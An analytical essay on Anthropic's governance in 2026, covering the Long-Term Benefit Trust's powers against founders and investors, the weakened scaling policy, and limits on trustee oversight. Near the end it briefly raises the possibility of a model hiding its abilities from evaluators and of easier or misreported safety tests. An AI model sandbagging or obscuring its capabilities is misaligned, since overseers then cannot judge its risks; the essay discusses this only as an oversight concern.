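If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release and the founders disagreed, the founders would probably win at first, because they manage the company and the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees can't order anyone to hold back the model.

To stop a model's release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected. Four of the seven directors could tell Amodei to stop the release and could dismiss him if he refused. If those directors sided with Amodei, the trustees could use the Class T share to replace them. The founders couldn't prevent this by voting, because the Class F share carries no vote on the Trust's seats. So the trustees should eventually be able to stop the release, if they can find willing directors and the model isn't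 already in wide use by then.

The trustees also have to keep their board seats filled. They gained a majority of the sitting directors on April 14, 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another director they had chosen, resigned the following month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the trustees had still not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

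So for about five months, Amodei might have cast the deciding vote on whether to release his own company's model. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority of the board. The trustees had the right to elect a majority throughout this period, and the founders had done nothing to take it away, but the trustees hadn't used it.

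Even a full board might not put safety first. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that the trustees must make sure Anthropic pursues both profit and its mission. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission when deciding on safety. A trustee who judged a small risk worth taking for a large commercial gain could be following the Trust's purpose.

### If the founders want a merger

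A merger needs the consent of both groups. Under Delaware law the board has to approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it. If the founders wanted to sell Anthropic and the trustees didn't, the four directors elected by the Trust could refuse, and the founders would never get to vote their 50.1%. If the directors approved a sale that the founders opposed, the founders could vote it down. If the founders deadlocked, the Class A shareholders would decide.

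Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could also turn down a rich bidder with a poor record on safety. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Twitter's directors did not have this freedom in 2022. Elon Musk's offer was so high that they would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him.

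A hostile buyer couldn't bypass the board by buying shares from investors. Even if it bought every Class A and Class N share and converted the Class N shares into Class A, it would have 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's four seats, so it couldn't elect any director against the founders' wishes.

The trustees have less protection if the founders arrange a deal short of a merger. The charter loops examined required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to intervene, but not a veto like the one the independent directors of The Times had over the sale of their newspapers.

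The founders could also resign and take much of the staff with them. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at OpenAI in 2023 had almost the same effect as a takeover, and no shareholder had to approve it. Anthropic takes Class E shares away from anyone who joins a competitor, but those shares have no claim on profits, so employees would lose only the votes that come with them.

### If investors want to remove the Trust

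Investors would have very little chance of removing the Trust if the founders were united in opposing its removal. This is a big change, because until the listing, critics who doubted that the Trust could do much mainly cited investors' power to remove it.

Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 with what it called a failsafe, which let a large enough majority of shareholders end the trustees' powers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the arrangement as an experiment and said that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. The reported threshold before the listing was 85%. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's largely because of the failsafe.

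Others saw the same rule as a weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Its author later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the author reported the voting thresholds for changing the Trust and found them only slightly reassuring.

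Investors can't easily use the charter to remove the Trust. In the September 2026 version, loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the trustees. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

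The Class F share changes the arithmetic of an 85% threshold. Suppose removing the Trust takes 85% of the general vote and the founders' votes count. If the founders are opposed, every Class A shareholder together can reach only 49.9%. If the founders are in favor, they need a fraction *a* of the Class A votes such that

50.1 + 49.9*a* ≥ 85, which means *a* ≥ 0.70.

| The founders' position | Class A votes needed to remove the Trust |
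| --- | --- |
| United against removal | Removal is impossible |
| United in favor | About 70% |
| Deadlocked, or fewer than three left | 85% |

Under this rule, the founders could protect the trustees from investors as long as they stayed united and at least three of them remained. Removing the trustees would be hard for the founders too, though they hold some of the Class A votes they would need. According to Rijo, Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities can't revoke. If the threshold excluded the founders' share, investors would again need 85% of the Class A votes, which is very hard to reach in a public company because many small shareholders never vote.

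Employees also have a role under the current rules. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the planned employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, that power has moved from the investors to the people who work at Anthropic.

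The old criticism that shareholders could overrule the Trust is therefore mostly out of date for outside investors. Neither a hedge fund nor Amazon or Google can gain that power by buying shares. But the trustees are supposed to supervise the company's management, and the founders who lead it are now the people best able to remove the trustees. Founders and employees probably know more about AI safety than the average investor, but they are also the most likely to resent a good trustee.

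Anthropic's employees would probably decide a serious dispute. If the directors chosen by the trustees dismissed Amodei, the other founders could ask the staff to help them overrule the Trust. Anthropic's staff own valuable stock, as OpenAI's did when they backed Sam Altman in 2023. But some Anthropic employees joined because they were worried about AI, and they might support trustees who could explain the danger.

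### Anthropic's record in 2026

Three decisions from 2026 show how Anthropic treated its safety commitments when keeping them required sacrifices. All three came before the founders received their 50.1%, so they are better evidence of the founders' and trustees' inclinations than of how the new rules will work.

Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause, regardless of what rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A lab slightly behind could continue developing a model it considers dangerous under this rule.

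There are reasonable arguments for the change. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, argued that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on. *The Trust*, an essay about the company's governance, adds that a fixed limit gave Anthropic an incentive to misreport whether its models were close to it. But the old promise was supposed to withstand competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", and by that standard the promise to pause was not durable.

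The policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees are not known to have objected. They couldn't have relied on their directors to block the change, because those directors did not become a majority until April. But according to Zinner, the trustees' right to elect a majority dates from that same February, so they could have filled the last seat and asked the new board to restore the promise. They did fill the seat, but the board did not restore the promise.

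The trustees do have a role in the system that replaced it. Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks, and the Trust can request an outside review of them, according to *The Filing* on thesythesis.ai. A review could help the trustees learn of a danger, but a critical one would not stop a release. Anthropic is also unlikely to bring back a promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as supporting a slower pace of development only if the whole industry adopts it.

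In the same week as the policy change, Anthropic kept a different commitment by refusing to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

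Amodei announced the refusal himself, and the trustees had no known part in it. Defenders of founder control can fairly cite this as an example of a founder keeping a promise under pressure, but he did so without a majority of the votes. Investors had no obvious way to overrule him quickly, and many customers and employees admired the decision.

In the third decision, in April, Anthropic gave its new model Mythos only to selected organizations because it was unusually good at hacking. This is the only one of the three in which the trustees reportedly had some influence. Any influence was probably through advice, since their directors were only just becoming a majority. Management had its own reasons to be careful, because criminal use of Mythos could have led to lawsuits and government action. The episode shows that trustees can be part of a cautious decision, but it is weak evidence that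 they caused it.

The founders and trustees are not publicly known to have ever overruled each other. They may agree, or each may adjust its plans to avoid a fight. The directors of The Times believed that they achieved most through deterrence, and Anthropic's trustees might say the same. But deterrence depends on the founders believing that the trustees would replace directors over a safety dispute, and leaving a seat empty for months can't have encouraged that belief.

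### What the trustees know and who chooses them

Critics worry that the trustees, who don't run the lab, depend on the company for information. A manager who wants to release a model has little reason to emphasize its worst test results. The Trust's designers tried to address this by requiring advance notice of major decisions. Notice helps with events everyone recognizes as important, such as a transfer of a powerful model, but it helps less when staff quietly make a test easier.

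Outside testers could give the trustees a second source of information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but do not belong to it. The trustees might still need help understanding the findings, since few trustees are specialists in AI safety.

Recent trustees have distinguished careers in other fields. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, followed in July, and Kahn (2026) reported the most recent appointment, that of Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, in October. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke's experience of financial crises may help him decide when to act on incomplete evidence, but it won't enable him to tell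 whether a model is hiding its abilities.

The process for replacing trustees could make these gaps last. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. This keeps investors and founders from filling the Trust with their allies. But a trustee who irritates the others can lose their seat within a year, and nobody outside the group can correct its blind spots without using the kill switch.

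The designers respond to the problem of self-selection by arguing that the trustees have no shares and so gain nothing from a risky release. This addresses greed better than deference. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and people who owe their positions to a company's founders, and generally admire them, may find it hard to dismiss a founder. Any board could have this problem, but shareholders can replace most boards.

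For years critics also complained that they couldn't read the rules. As late as October 7, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might have required the trustees to choose certain directors. Less than three weeks later, the company filed its trust and founder agreements with the prospectus. Going public let outsiders examine how the trustees could lose their power, though it also put Anthropic under new pressure to make a profit.

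The trustees can now also comment publicly on the company. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the Trust. The company writes the rest and assesses itself against goals it chose, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Investors and employees would find a critical commentary from the trustees hard to ignore, and writing one would be much easier for the trustees than replacing the board.

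Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Outsiders can now read the agreement that governs the trustees, but they can't tell how long a safety delay could last before Anthropic began to lose funding.
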